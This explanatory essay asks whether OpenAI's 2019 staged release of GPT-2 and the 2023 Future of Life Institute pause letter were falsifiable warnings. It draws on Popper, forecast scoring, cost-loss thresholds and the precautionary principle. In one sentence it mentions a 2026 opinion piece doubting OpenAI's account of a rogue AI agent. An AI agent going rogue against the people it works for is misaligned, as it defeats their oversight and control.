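# Were OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 and the 2023 AI pause letter falsifiable warnings?

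## The two calls and why their record is disputed

In February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced a text-writing system, GPT-2, and declined to release the full version because people might misuse it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 nine months after announcing it, and no laboratory paused training after the letter. Critics now cite both episodes as warnings of harm that never came, while defenders answer that neither text contained a prediction.

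People cite these two cases when new warnings appear. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. In reply, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) began with the 2023 letter and the remark that three years later "humans are still around". The next month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune 2026). Also in July, an opinion piece in the Guardian urged readers to doubt OpenAI's account of a rogue AI agent, and gave GPT-2 as its first example. Since the record of 2019 and 2023 affects how much people believe new warnings in 2026, it matters whether they have that record right.

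### GPT-2, February to November 2019

A language model is a program that estimates which word comes next in a text. It can turn an opening sentence into a paragraph or a page by repeatedly adding a likely next word. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI blog post that announced the system, explains that the pages came from links that Reddit users had posted and other users had voted up. The model could also answer some questions, and summarise and translate a little, because text on the web contains many examples of people doing those things.

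A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. The program predicts a word, compares it with the word that actually followed, and shifts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely next time. The University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* explains that after many such corrections, the numbers together encode what the model has learned about language, knowledge and reasoning. People use the number of parameters as a rough measure of a model's size.

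OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes: 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In its first posts, OpenAI gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million. Size mattered to the release decision because larger versions tended to write more coherent text. In OpenAI's own report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that OpenAI did not publish all four models at once because of the danger that the larger ones would be misused.

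On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a blog post, a technical paper and the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. The company worried that people would use the system to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It also knew that withholding the models would not work for long, since other researchers had the skill to build the same thing. It hoped to limit how many organisations could publish such a model at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to do. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment" and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

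That first announcement gave no schedule for releasing the rest. One took shape in May, when OpenAI published the 355-million model and called its method staged release, which meant publishing progressively larger versions of a model, with time between them to study misuse. It also published text samples from all four sizes so that others could work on detecting machine-written prose, and shared the two largest models privately with selected partners. It reasoned in part that many groups could by then train something as capable as the 355-million version, so withholding that version would have achieved little.

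The 774-million-parameter model followed in August, together with the first version of the report. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and four partner institutions were studying the system. Cornell University was studying how readily people believe its output, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin whether statistical methods can detect its text. OpenAI planned to release the last model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change the plan.

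In November 2019 OpenAI published the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, the last step in its staged release, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so this step gave the public little that it could not get elsewhere. OpenAI went ahead anyway, to give the field one complete example of a staged release. Opinion on the method stayed split. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 survey of release methods, noted that OpenAI's nine-month release had set off a debate and that other researchers still recommended the approach.

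### The pause letter, March 2023 to March 2024

The second call came from outside the companies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is dated 22 March 2023, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. Most of the public heard of the letter about a week later. Mila, the research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known signers, gave 29 March as the day he co-signed. Someone shared the text on social media before FLI meant to publish it, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed, which FLI then had to remove.

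FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits that work on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signers had no part in the drafting and first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign. FLI also acknowledged that not all of them agreed with every word. The letter's wording is therefore stronger evidence of what FLI thought than of what signers such as Elon Musk or the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak thought.

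The signatories of the 2023 letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them.

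FLI had to clarify the limits of this request almost immediately. It was not asking anyone to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" had no agreed meaning, so FLI suggested using training computation as a proxy and applying the pause above some threshold. It conceded that the letter's wider reforms would take longer than six months. As a precedent, it cited molecular biologists, who had halted recombinant DNA experiments and met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules for resuming them.

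The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023 and more than 30,000 by September, when the six months ran out. FLI then published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and its emphasis moved from asking companies to stop to asking lawmakers to act. On the letter's first anniversary, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. Governments had done more, and Aguirre listed President Biden's executive order on safety testing, a declaration on AI safety that 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain, and the European Union's AI Act. He did not show that the letter caused any of these measures.

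OpenAI owned the model it was worried about and withheld it in 2019. FLI had no control over the work it wanted stopped, so it could only ask the laboratories to pause, and they carried on.

### What the two sides say

Doubts about GPT-2 began with the announcement. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* described a rush of news stories about an AI too dangerous to release. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalled that many academic researchers thought the claims of increased risk were overblown or disingenuous, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. A researcher writing in The Guardian (*Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, 2026) remembered being annoyed at the time, because without the model there was little to study. OpenAI has since moved some way towards the critics, citing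 GPT-2 in its statement of safety principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, as a case of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power.

Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, raised the same objection to the pause letter within three months. It compared the letter to failed prophecies about extinction and oil, and advised readers to be skeptical of fears about AI. The Internet Governance Project made the same argument in 2026 when it remarked that humans are still around.

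People tend to confuse two replies. The first is that withholding GPT-2 was a good decision. Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later left OpenAI, defends the caution as sensible. Nolan quotes his objections to OpenAI's revised history, in which he says that the company released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts thanked it for doing so. The second reply is that neither text made a claim that could come true or fail to come true, because OpenAI held back a model, which is an act, and FLI asked for a delay, which is a request. A person could accept either reply and reject the other, because a decision to wait may be prudent even when the forecast behind it turns out wrong, and a text that contains no forecast may still ask for something foolish.

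Critics can fairly dispute the claim that nobody predicted anything. A company withholds its own work, or a nonprofit asks a whole industry to stop, only if it thinks some harm is likely enough to justify doing so. If the warners later deny having believed this, no outcome could have proved their warning wrong, so it could not earn credit if harm did occur.

### Calls, forecasts and false alarms

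Much of this dispute comes from using "warning" for two things. A **precautionary call** is a public act or request that delays or limits a technology because it might do harm. OpenAI's February 2019 decision was such an act, and FLI's letter was such a request. A **forecast** is a statement about how likely an event is within a stated time. In a very clear example from the list in Reason, S. Dillon Ripley, then secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, said that 75 percent of all living animal species would be extinct before 2000. Because Ripley named an event, a quantity and a date, anyone could see when 2000 arrived that the forecast had failed.

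A **false alarm** is a warning of an event that does not occur, although it would have been noticed if it had. Suppose a burglar alarm rings and the owner finds the television still in its place. The owner now knows that nobody stole the television, but has learned very little about whether someone copied some papers, because copying them would leave nothing missing.

The term is part of a scheme that researchers use to judge any kind of detector, from smoke alarms to medical tests. The scheme sorts cases by whether someone gave a warning and whether the event took place.

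| | The harm occurs | The harm does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned of it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Nobody warned of it** | Miss | Correct silence |

A count of false alarms is not enough to judge how good someone is at warning of danger, because it leaves out the dangers they missed. A smoke detector with no battery never gives a false alarm, but it misses every fire. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does and how bad a miss would be, so people put up with a detector that sometimes goes off over burnt toast.

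Critics put both GPT-2 and the pause letter in the top right-hand cell. To place a warning there, one has to know which harm it was about and by when that harm was due, because the choice of column depends on both. Ripley's sentence gives both. In the two AI texts, one has to look for sentences that do the same, that is, for **falsifiable** statements, which some possible observation would contradict. A claim about what a model can do, or about what rival laboratories can build, may well be falsifiable, but a request to stop training for six months is not, and such texts usually mix requests, claims, worries and rhetorical questions in the same paragraph. Which sentences in these two texts could have turned out false, and did they?

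## What a warning has to state before it can be proved wrong

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed the best-known test for whether a statement could turn out false. He wanted to distinguish science from everything else, and relying on observation was not enough, since astrologers do that too. In *Science as Falsification*, he granted that astrology had a "stupendous mass of empirical evidence" from horoscopes and biographies, but denied that it met scientific standards. His test was whether experience could refute the statement. "It will rain here tomorrow" passes because a dry day would refute it, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" fails because it is true whatever the weather. Both examples come from *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his main book on the subject.

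In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper compared laws of nature to prohibitions. He restated the conservation of energy as "there is no perpetual motion machine", which a single working machine would refute. A law that rules out more is more informative, because more observations could refute it.

Claims that something exists, by contrast, can be proved but not disproved. One white raven would prove that white ravens exist, but no number of black ones could prove that they don't, because nobody can search every place and every time. Popper was writing about scientific theories, but the same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose an engineer says that a dam "will fail some day." If it collapses, the engineer was right. However long it stands, the engineer can reply that the day has not come yet, so the warning can never be proved wrong.

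"This dam can fail" is an even weaker claim. It means only that failure is possible, and possible events often never happen. Even if the dam stood for a century and its owners then took it down intact, that would not prove the claim wrong.

People also use "can" for abilities, though, and those claims are often easy to test. Anyone with a bucket and a stopwatch can check whether a pump can move 500 litres a minute. Many claims about what a language model can do are testable in a similar way, by choosing a task, running the model a fixed number of times and counting the successes. "Somebody can find a harmful use for this model" is more like the claim about white ravens. Such a claim becomes testable only with enough detail about where to look. Popper's example was the element hafnium, which nobody could find until Niels Bohr used his theory to predict several of its properties.

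Popper never claimed that unfalsifiable statements are meaningless, and he called the belief that he did a myth. "This dam can fail" may be true and an excellent reason to send an inspector, even though no outcome could prove the engineer who said it wrong.

### From "this dam may fail" to a forecast

Before anyone can score a warning, its author has to specify the event, the system that causes it, the date, the probability and the conditions. Someone who warns that "this dam may fail" has identified the dam, but not what counts as failure, when it would happen, how likely it is or under what conditions.

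Our engineer first has to define the event. "Fail" could mean a total collapse, water running over the top, or a crack that a crew repairs in a week. The engineer settles on a release of at least one million cubic metres of water.

That much water could also reach the village from a swollen river, or a landslide could push it over a sound dam, so the engineer specifies a breach in the main wall. A forecast of harm from OpenAI's GPT-2 would have needed to be just as specific about the cause. Other groups soon replicated the model, so the forecaster would have had to decide in advance whether abuse of their copies counted.

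The date is easy to add, and the engineer picks 1 January 2031. For the probability, the engineer replaces "may" with 10 percent.

The last field is the conditions. The engineer is worried about the dam when its reservoir is full, so the forecast applies only if the owner keeps the water high. If the owner lowers it, the forecast lapses, and nobody scores it as right or wrong. A forecast that began "if OpenAI releases the full model this month" would also have lapsed, because OpenAI did not release it that month. This is awkward for people who issue warnings, because a conditional warning can't be scored if everyone heeds it.

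The finished forecast reads: "If the owner keeps the reservoir above 80 percent of capacity, there is a 10 percent chance that the main wall will breach and release at least one million cubic metres of water before 1 January 2031."

People could still disagree about whether this forecast came true. The owner might lower the water for two weeks of maintenance, or a saboteur might blow up the dam. Forecasters deal with such cases by writing **resolution criteria**, which are rules set in advance for which observations settle the forecast. The engineer's criteria might name the dam regulator's incident reports as the source, exclude sabotage, and cancel the forecast if the water stays below 80 percent for more than 30 consecutive days.

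Forecasters check the wording of a question with what they call the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who sees the future perfectly, but cannot read the asker's mind, could answer yes or no without asking what it meant. "Will the dam fail?" does not pass, because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as failing.

The rule for judging a warning has to be set before the outcome because people are good at explaining outcomes away. Popper conceded that anyone can avoid a refutation by adding an assumption or changing a definition afterwards, and he made it part of scientific method not to do so. An engineer would be changing a definition by announcing in 2031 that a hairline crack was the predicted "failure", as would a critic who decided then that the engineer had predicted the village would be destroyed.

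### How people read "may" and "could"

Many warnings use a word when they should give a numerical probability. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that people commonly prefer words to numbers when they talk about uncertainty. But readers interpret the same word as very different numbers.

*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes how Sherman Kent discovered that people can agree on the wording of a forecast while disagreeing about the odds it expresses. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which revised drafts of the US government's intelligence estimates before a committee of agency heads approved them. An estimate issued in March 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds the board had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was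 startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The estimate named an event and a year, but nobody could have scored it because the phrase had no agreed probability.

Kent wanted analysts to keep "possible", "may", "might" and "could" for events whose odds they could not estimate at all. In his example, a horse with three legs could possibly win a race. Readers did not take the words that way. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put numbers on 41 expressions. These are some of the analysts' answers:

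| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |

When someone marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so an analyst who agreed with Kent and answered "anywhere from 10 to 90" went down as 50. Some of the 50s in the lower rows probably came from analysts who meant an even chance, and others from analysts who meant that they had no idea.

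Later studies found a similar spread among other groups. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled studies of how laypeople read medical risks. "Possible" averaged 43 percent, with individual samples averaging from 37 to 62 percent. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, in which most readings of "real possibility" fell between about 20 and 80 percent, the same range Kent had found on his board.

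Professionals who write warnings also disagree about what their words mean. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 19 Scottish avalanche forecasters how many slopes in 100 would avalanche if triggering one was "possible". The answers ran from 2 to 50. More than half put "likely" at 50 or below. Ebert and colleagues suggest that when an event is rare and deadly, some forecasters consider even a 10 percent chance high and choose their words accordingly. If people who warn about other disasters do the same, the probability they mean by "could" may be lower than their readers suppose.

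According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people's readings of the UN climate panel's probability words matched the panel's definitions poorly, and giving them the table of definitions improved the match only slightly. It is therefore safer to state the probability as a number in the sentence than to rely on a glossary.

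*Vague verbiage in forecasting* also argues that "may" and "could" let pundits claim credit if the event happens and avoid blame if it does not. That is sometimes true, but the vagueness can also hurt whoever issued the warning. If the event does not happen, a critic who reads "could" as an even chance will see a failed prediction, while a defender who reads it as 2 percent will see nothing to explain. Both readings are within the range these studies found, so the two can argue about the word for years without settling their disagreement.

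### Requests, questions and value judgements

A public warning usually contains several kinds of sentence. Suppose an engineer writes to a village council: "The main wall has a crack two metres long. Lower the reservoir this week. Are we going to wait for a funeral? No water bill is worth a life." Only the sentence about the crack is plainly true or false.

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle sorted utterances by what the speaker is trying to do with them. An assertive, which he then called a "representative", commits the speaker to something being the case, while a directive is an attempt to get the hearer to do something. He illustrated the difference with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops in a supermarket from a list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he takes. At the end the two lists are identical. But if the detective has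 written "bacon" and the man bought pork chops, the detective can fix the mistake by correcting his list. If the man was supposed to buy bacon and bought pork chops, changing his list doesn't fix the mistake.

An assertion can be false because it describes the world, whereas a request is an attempt to change it. "Lower the reservoir this week" does not become false if the council refuses. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's request for a six-month pause failed when the laboratories carried on training, but that did not make it false.

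The verb "warn" covers both directives and assertions. Searle gives "I warn you to stay away from my wife" as an example of a directive and "I warn you that the bull is about to charge" as an example of an assertion, and adds that a warning can be both at once. *Threats, Warnings, and Assertions*, a handbook chapter that builds on his scheme, treats conditional warnings as combinations of several acts. So when one side says a text was only a request and the other says it was a prediction, each may be partly right.

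Searle counted questions as directives too, because they ask the hearer to say something. But the writer of a rhetorical question wants no answer. "Are we going to wait for a funeral?" leads readers to conclude that people will probably die if the council does nothing, though the engineer never wrote that. That conclusion is an **implied claim**, something an audience can reasonably infer from an act or text that does not state it. An implied claim has to be written out in full before anyone can test it, and it is fair to hold the author only to what a reasonable reader would infer.

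Value judgements are different again, because no inspection of the dam would settle them. Two councillors could agree about the crack, the water level and the odds of a collapse, and still disagree about how much the village should pay to prevent one.

A request cannot be true or false, but the beliefs behind it can. An engineer who asks the council to lower the reservoir presumably believes that the wall is weak, that less water would relieve it, and that a collapse is likely enough to justify the expense. Inspectors can check the wall and calculate the load. The likelihood is harder to check, because the engineer has not given a number and because whether it justifies the expense is partly a value judgement. If the crack that worried the engineer turns out to be a streak of paint, the engineer made the request for a bad reason.

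### Scoring a forecast of 10 percent

One might object that this standard is too strict for probabilities. The engineer gave the dam a 10 percent chance of breaching. That forecast fits whether the dam is still standing in 2031 or has collapsed, because events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen. On this view, the careful forecast is no easier to refute than "this dam may fail".

Popper accepted that no finite run of coin tosses strictly contradicts the claim that a coin is fair, since a fair coin can produce any run. Yet physicists routinely reject probability claims. Popper called this practical falsification and said it rests on a decision to treat very improbable results as ruled out. A fair coin gives ten heads in a row about once in a thousand tries, and most people who saw this would want to check the coin.

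For forecasts, the equivalent is to score many of them together. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write each probability as a number *p* between 0 and 1, and write the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

Brier score = the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts.

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and the worst score is 1. Suppose the engineer gives each of ten dams a 10 percent chance of failing, and one of them fails. Each of the nine sound dams adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, and the failed one adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The total is 0.90, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.09. The table compares the engineer with a colleague who says no dam will fail and another who always says 50 percent.

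| Forecast for each of ten dams | No dam fails | One fails | Four fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If four dams fail, the engineer does worse than the colleague who always says 50 percent. If each dam had a 10 percent risk and they failed independently, four or more would fail only about 1.3 percent of the time. Most people would conclude that the engineer's numbers were too low. So a series of forecasts can be visibly wrong even though no single forecast in it can be.

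In the column where no dam fails, the colleague who denied all danger gets a perfect score and beats the engineer. That would happen about 35 percent of the time even if the engineer's 10 percent were exactly right. When one dam fails, the engineer wins, but by only 0.01. It takes a long series of forecasts to tell a good forecaster of rare events from someone who always says that nothing will happen.

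The withholding of GPT-2 and the pause letter are only two warnings, and they came from different organisations. If the harm that either one warned of did not occur, that should shift a reader's beliefs a little, but two cases are far too few for a score of this kind to show whether the people behind them judge danger well.

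## Deciding to be careful and predicting harm

People often pay to guard against events they do not expect. A family that insures its house against fire expects to get through the year without one, and if no fire occurs, nobody calls the insurance a failed prediction. The decision to insure still depends on a judgment about risk, because the family would not pay if it thought a fire was impossible. Meteorologists have a simple way to work out how likely a harm must be before a precaution makes sense, since their customers have to make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain forecasts.

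### The action threshold

The method is the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. Richardson explains it in *Predictability and economic value* with the example of someone worried about one kind of bad weather, such as ice on a road. Treating the road costs *C*, whether or not ice forms. Leaving it untreated costs *L* if ice forms and nothing otherwise.

Suppose ice forms with probability *p*. Doing nothing then costs *pL* on average, while treating the road always costs *C*. Treatment is cheaper when *pL* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*. That ratio is the **action threshold**, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth taking.

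In practice the threshold is often low. Richardson cites studies with thresholds of 12.5 percent for gritting roads in winter, 2 to 5 percent for orchard owners protecting trees from frost, and 1 to 12 percent for airlines deciding how much fuel to load. An orchard owner with a threshold of 2 percent should protect the trees on a night with a 3 percent chance of frost, even though there will be no frost on nearly all such nights.

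*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the model to Aesop's shepherd boy. It assumes that six villagers would each lose an hour's work, worth $10, by responding to an alarm, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and a wolf attack costs $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10 percent. If he follows this rule and his estimates are good, as many as 90 percent of his alarms could be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

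But people who have heard many false alarms, like those villagers, stop responding, so each false alarm makes the next warning less useful. When Roulston and Smith added this effect to the model, the best policy was sometimes to wait for much stronger evidence. In one version, where the precaution cost almost nothing compared with the loss, the forecaster did best to stay silent until the probability reached 58 percent. That version assumed that high and low probabilities are equally common. Where confident forecasts are rare and listeners have little patience, raising the threshold saved less than 5 percent. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters publish the probability itself and let each listener decide what to do.

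The simple model also assumes that a precaution works completely, and most don't. Let *e* be the share of the loss that the precaution averts. Someone who takes it pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Someone who does nothing expects to lose *pL*. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*,

and the action threshold becomes *C*/(*eL*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that lowering a reservoir costs the dam's owner 1 million in lost electricity. A breach would do 100 million of damage, or half that if the water were kept low. With *C* = 1, *L* = 100 and *e* = 0.5, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 percent. If the owner thinks the chance of a breach is 5 percent, doing nothing has an expected cost of 5 million. Lowering the water costs 1 million plus an expected 2.5 million in damage, for a total of 3.5 million, which is 1.5 million less. The owner should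 therefore lower the water, even while expecting a 95 percent chance that the dam will hold.

The formula treats every consequence as a sum of money and a small chance of a large loss as equivalent to its average. Many people don't. In an example from Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble loses slightly less on average. People with this preference will reasonably act at probabilities somewhat below the threshold. The formula also doesn't account for who bears each loss. The dam's owner loses the electricity, but the people downstream would lose their houses, and the two may never agree on *C* and *L*.

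### What a precaution says about someone's beliefs

If the owner accepts the figures above and is acting on them, an observer can infer from the lowered water that the owner thinks a breach is at least 2 percent likely. This is only a lower bound, because the owner would lower the water whether they thought the chance was 3 percent or 90 percent.

A precaution implies a claim, but usually a modest one. Critics of OpenAI and FLI go too far if they treat the precautions as claims that harm was likely. A precaution alone also doesn't specify the event, cause or date that a forecast needs.

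Even the lower bound depends on what the person taking the precaution thinks it will cost and how much damage they think it could prevent. If the dam's owner thinks a breach would do 1,000 million of damage, the threshold drops to 0.2 percent. If the owner thinks lowering the water would cost 10 million and a breach 100 million, it rises to 20 percent. Observers who use their own figures can easily attribute to the owner a belief they never held.

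Side benefits weaken the inference further. Some researchers suspected that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity. If the publicity helped the company more than the delay hurt it, then *C* was below zero, and OpenAI had reason to withhold the model even if it thought misuse impossible. Signing an open letter also takes little effort. A pause would have done much more harm to the laboratories and their customers, but a signature is evidence of the signer's estimate of the danger only if the signer took that harm into account.

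### How little one quiet outcome shows

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a breach at 0.1 percent and a warner puts it at 5 percent. If the threshold for lowering the water is 2 percent, the sceptic leaves it high and the warner wants it lowered. Their estimates differ by a factor of 50, yet both expect the dam to stand.

The year passes without a breach. The sceptic gave that outcome a probability of 0.999 and the warner gave it 0.95. Dividing the warner's probability by the sceptic's gives a **likelihood ratio**, which measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The ratio is about 0.951, so the quiet year favours the sceptic by about 1.05 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would now give the warner a 48.7 percent chance instead of 50.

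Evidence from years without harm does accumulate, because the likelihood ratios multiply. About 60 comparable and independent cases without harm would favour the sceptic by 20 to 1. A single breach would favour the warner by 0.05/0.001, or 50 to 1, and it would then take 78 cases without harm to cancel that out.

The table repeats the calculation for warners of varying confidence, always against a sceptic who says 0.1 percent. All the figures are illustrative.

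| Warner's probability of harm | One quiet case favours the sceptic by | Quiet cases needed for 20 to 1 | One harm favours the warner by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 to 1 | 332 | 10 to 1 |
| 5% | 1.05 to 1 | 60 | 50 to 1 |
| 20% | 1.25 to 1 | 14 | 200 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 5 | 500 to 1 |

This arithmetic assumes that someone would have noticed any harm and that the precaution did not prevent it. If both assumptions held for GPT-2 and the pause letter, and the people behind each meant that harm had about a 5 percent chance, seeing no harm in either case would lower an undecided reader's confidence in the warnings from 50 percent to about 47 percent. If they meant that harm was more likely than not, seeing none in either case would be strong evidence against the warnings. The critics therefore need to show that the warners expressed or implied a high probability of harm.

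Anyone who takes warnings seriously should worry that a person could routinely put the chance of harm at 5 percent when it is really 0.1 percent, and demand a precaution each time, for dozens of cases before anyone could detect the mistake from the record. Examining the warner's reasons is usually quicker, just as an inspector looks at a wall instead of waiting to see whether it falls.

### Delay as a way to learn

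The dam's owner had only two options, but people who worry about a new technology can often wait and decide later. Waiting has an advantage when it is reversible and acting at once is not. For example, a developer that holds back a model can still publish it next month, but once it publishes the model's parameters, also called its weights, it cannot retrieve the copies that other people have downloaded.

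Suppose that publishing a model would bring benefits of 15 but has a 10 percent chance of also causing harm of 100. Publishing today is then worth 15 − 10 = 5 on average, and never publishing is worth 0. If those were the only options, the developer should publish.

Now suppose the developer can delay publication for a study that will establish whether the model is harmful, and that doing so reduces the developer's benefit by 1. There is a nine in ten chance that the study will find the model harmless, in which case the developer publishes it for a benefit of 15. Otherwise the developer withholds it and gets nothing. The average benefit is 13.5, or 12.5 after subtracting 1 for the delay and study. Waiting is therefore worth more than twice as much as publishing today, even though the developer thinks the model is probably harmless. Economists call what someone gains by keeping a choice open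 "option value".

All of that gain comes from what the developer learns from the study. If the developer learns nothing, it publishes anyway and ends up with 4 instead of 5. With these numbers, and a study that never labels a harmless model harmful, the delay is worthwhile only if the study identifies at least 12 percent of the harmful ones. So it is fair to ask anyone who proposes a delay what they hope to learn. OpenAI hoped to learn about misuse, and FLI wanted time for experts to write safety rules.

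Waiting is also less useful if someone else is about to publish the same thing, which was part of OpenAI's reason for releasing the 355-million-parameter model in May 2019. And a delay can never be fully reversed, because publishing the model later doesn't give people back the months in which they could have used it.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers and philosophers were arguing about how much proof a precaution needs long before anyone worried about language models. The argument centres on the precautionary principle, which grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s. According to Sunstein, a legal scholar and one of the principle's best-known critics, at least fourteen international documents contained some version of it by 2003.

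Versions of the precautionary principle differ a great deal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two famous ones. Under the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The Wingspread Statement, written in 1998 by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment. It doesn't require measures to be cost-effective, and it puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

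Sunstein accepts weak forms like Rio's. People buy smoke detectors without proof that their house will burn, and he thinks governments should reason the same way. He considers the weak form a truism, but a useful one, because nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. In the cost-loss model, the weak form means that not knowing *p* exactly doesn't justify ignoring the danger. Sunstein attacks the strong form, which calls for regulating any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. It requires action before anyone has compared *p* × *e* × *L* with *C*.

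Some critics reject the precautionary principle as unscientific. Gail Charnley, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, compared the dispute to the one between evolution and creationism. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) reply in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* that the principle, unlike creationism, does not contradict science. Someone who follows it can read the same studies, and give them the same weight, as someone who demands full proof. They differ only in how much evidence they want before they act. Science alone cannot settle that question, so if "unscientific" means not based on science alone, a rule of waiting for full proof is equally unscientific.

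Sandin and colleagues add that a researcher and a regulator have good reason to set different standards. In pure science, announcing an effect that isn't there is usually worse than missing a real one, but for a regulator, declaring a poison harmless may be the worse mistake.

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which is also dangerous. Long trials for a new medicine protect patients from side effects, but other patients may die before the medicine reaches them. If a possible health risk is enough to rule out an action, a government can neither approve the medicine nor delay it. Similarly, a pause in AI development might prevent an accident, but it might also hold up medical research or let a less careful developer take the lead.

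Sandin and colleagues answer that any decision rule leads to bad decisions when people consider only one danger. They would apply the precautionary principle to precautions too, so a regulator considering a pesticide ban would also consider the risk of famine. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks this is not enough, because someone who considers both dangers may find that the principle rules out both the pesticide and the ban, as Sunstein predicted.

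Steel's solution is proportionality, which he splits into two requirements, according to Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Consistency means that the standard of harm and evidence that triggers a precaution must not also rule out that precaution because of its side effects. Efficiency means choosing the cheaper of two precautions when the principle supports both.

In Steel's climate change example, unchecked warming could severely harm many millions of people, which he counts as a catastrophe. He doesn't count the cost of an effective carbon tax as one, though it is an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent of world output by 2050. A rule of preventing plausible catastrophes therefore gives a reason for the tax and none against it. Manson objects that Steel never defines "catastrophe" or explains how to compare an economic catastrophe with a medical one. He has a similar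 complaint about "irreversible", which Steel seems to use for any damage that takes a long time to repair.

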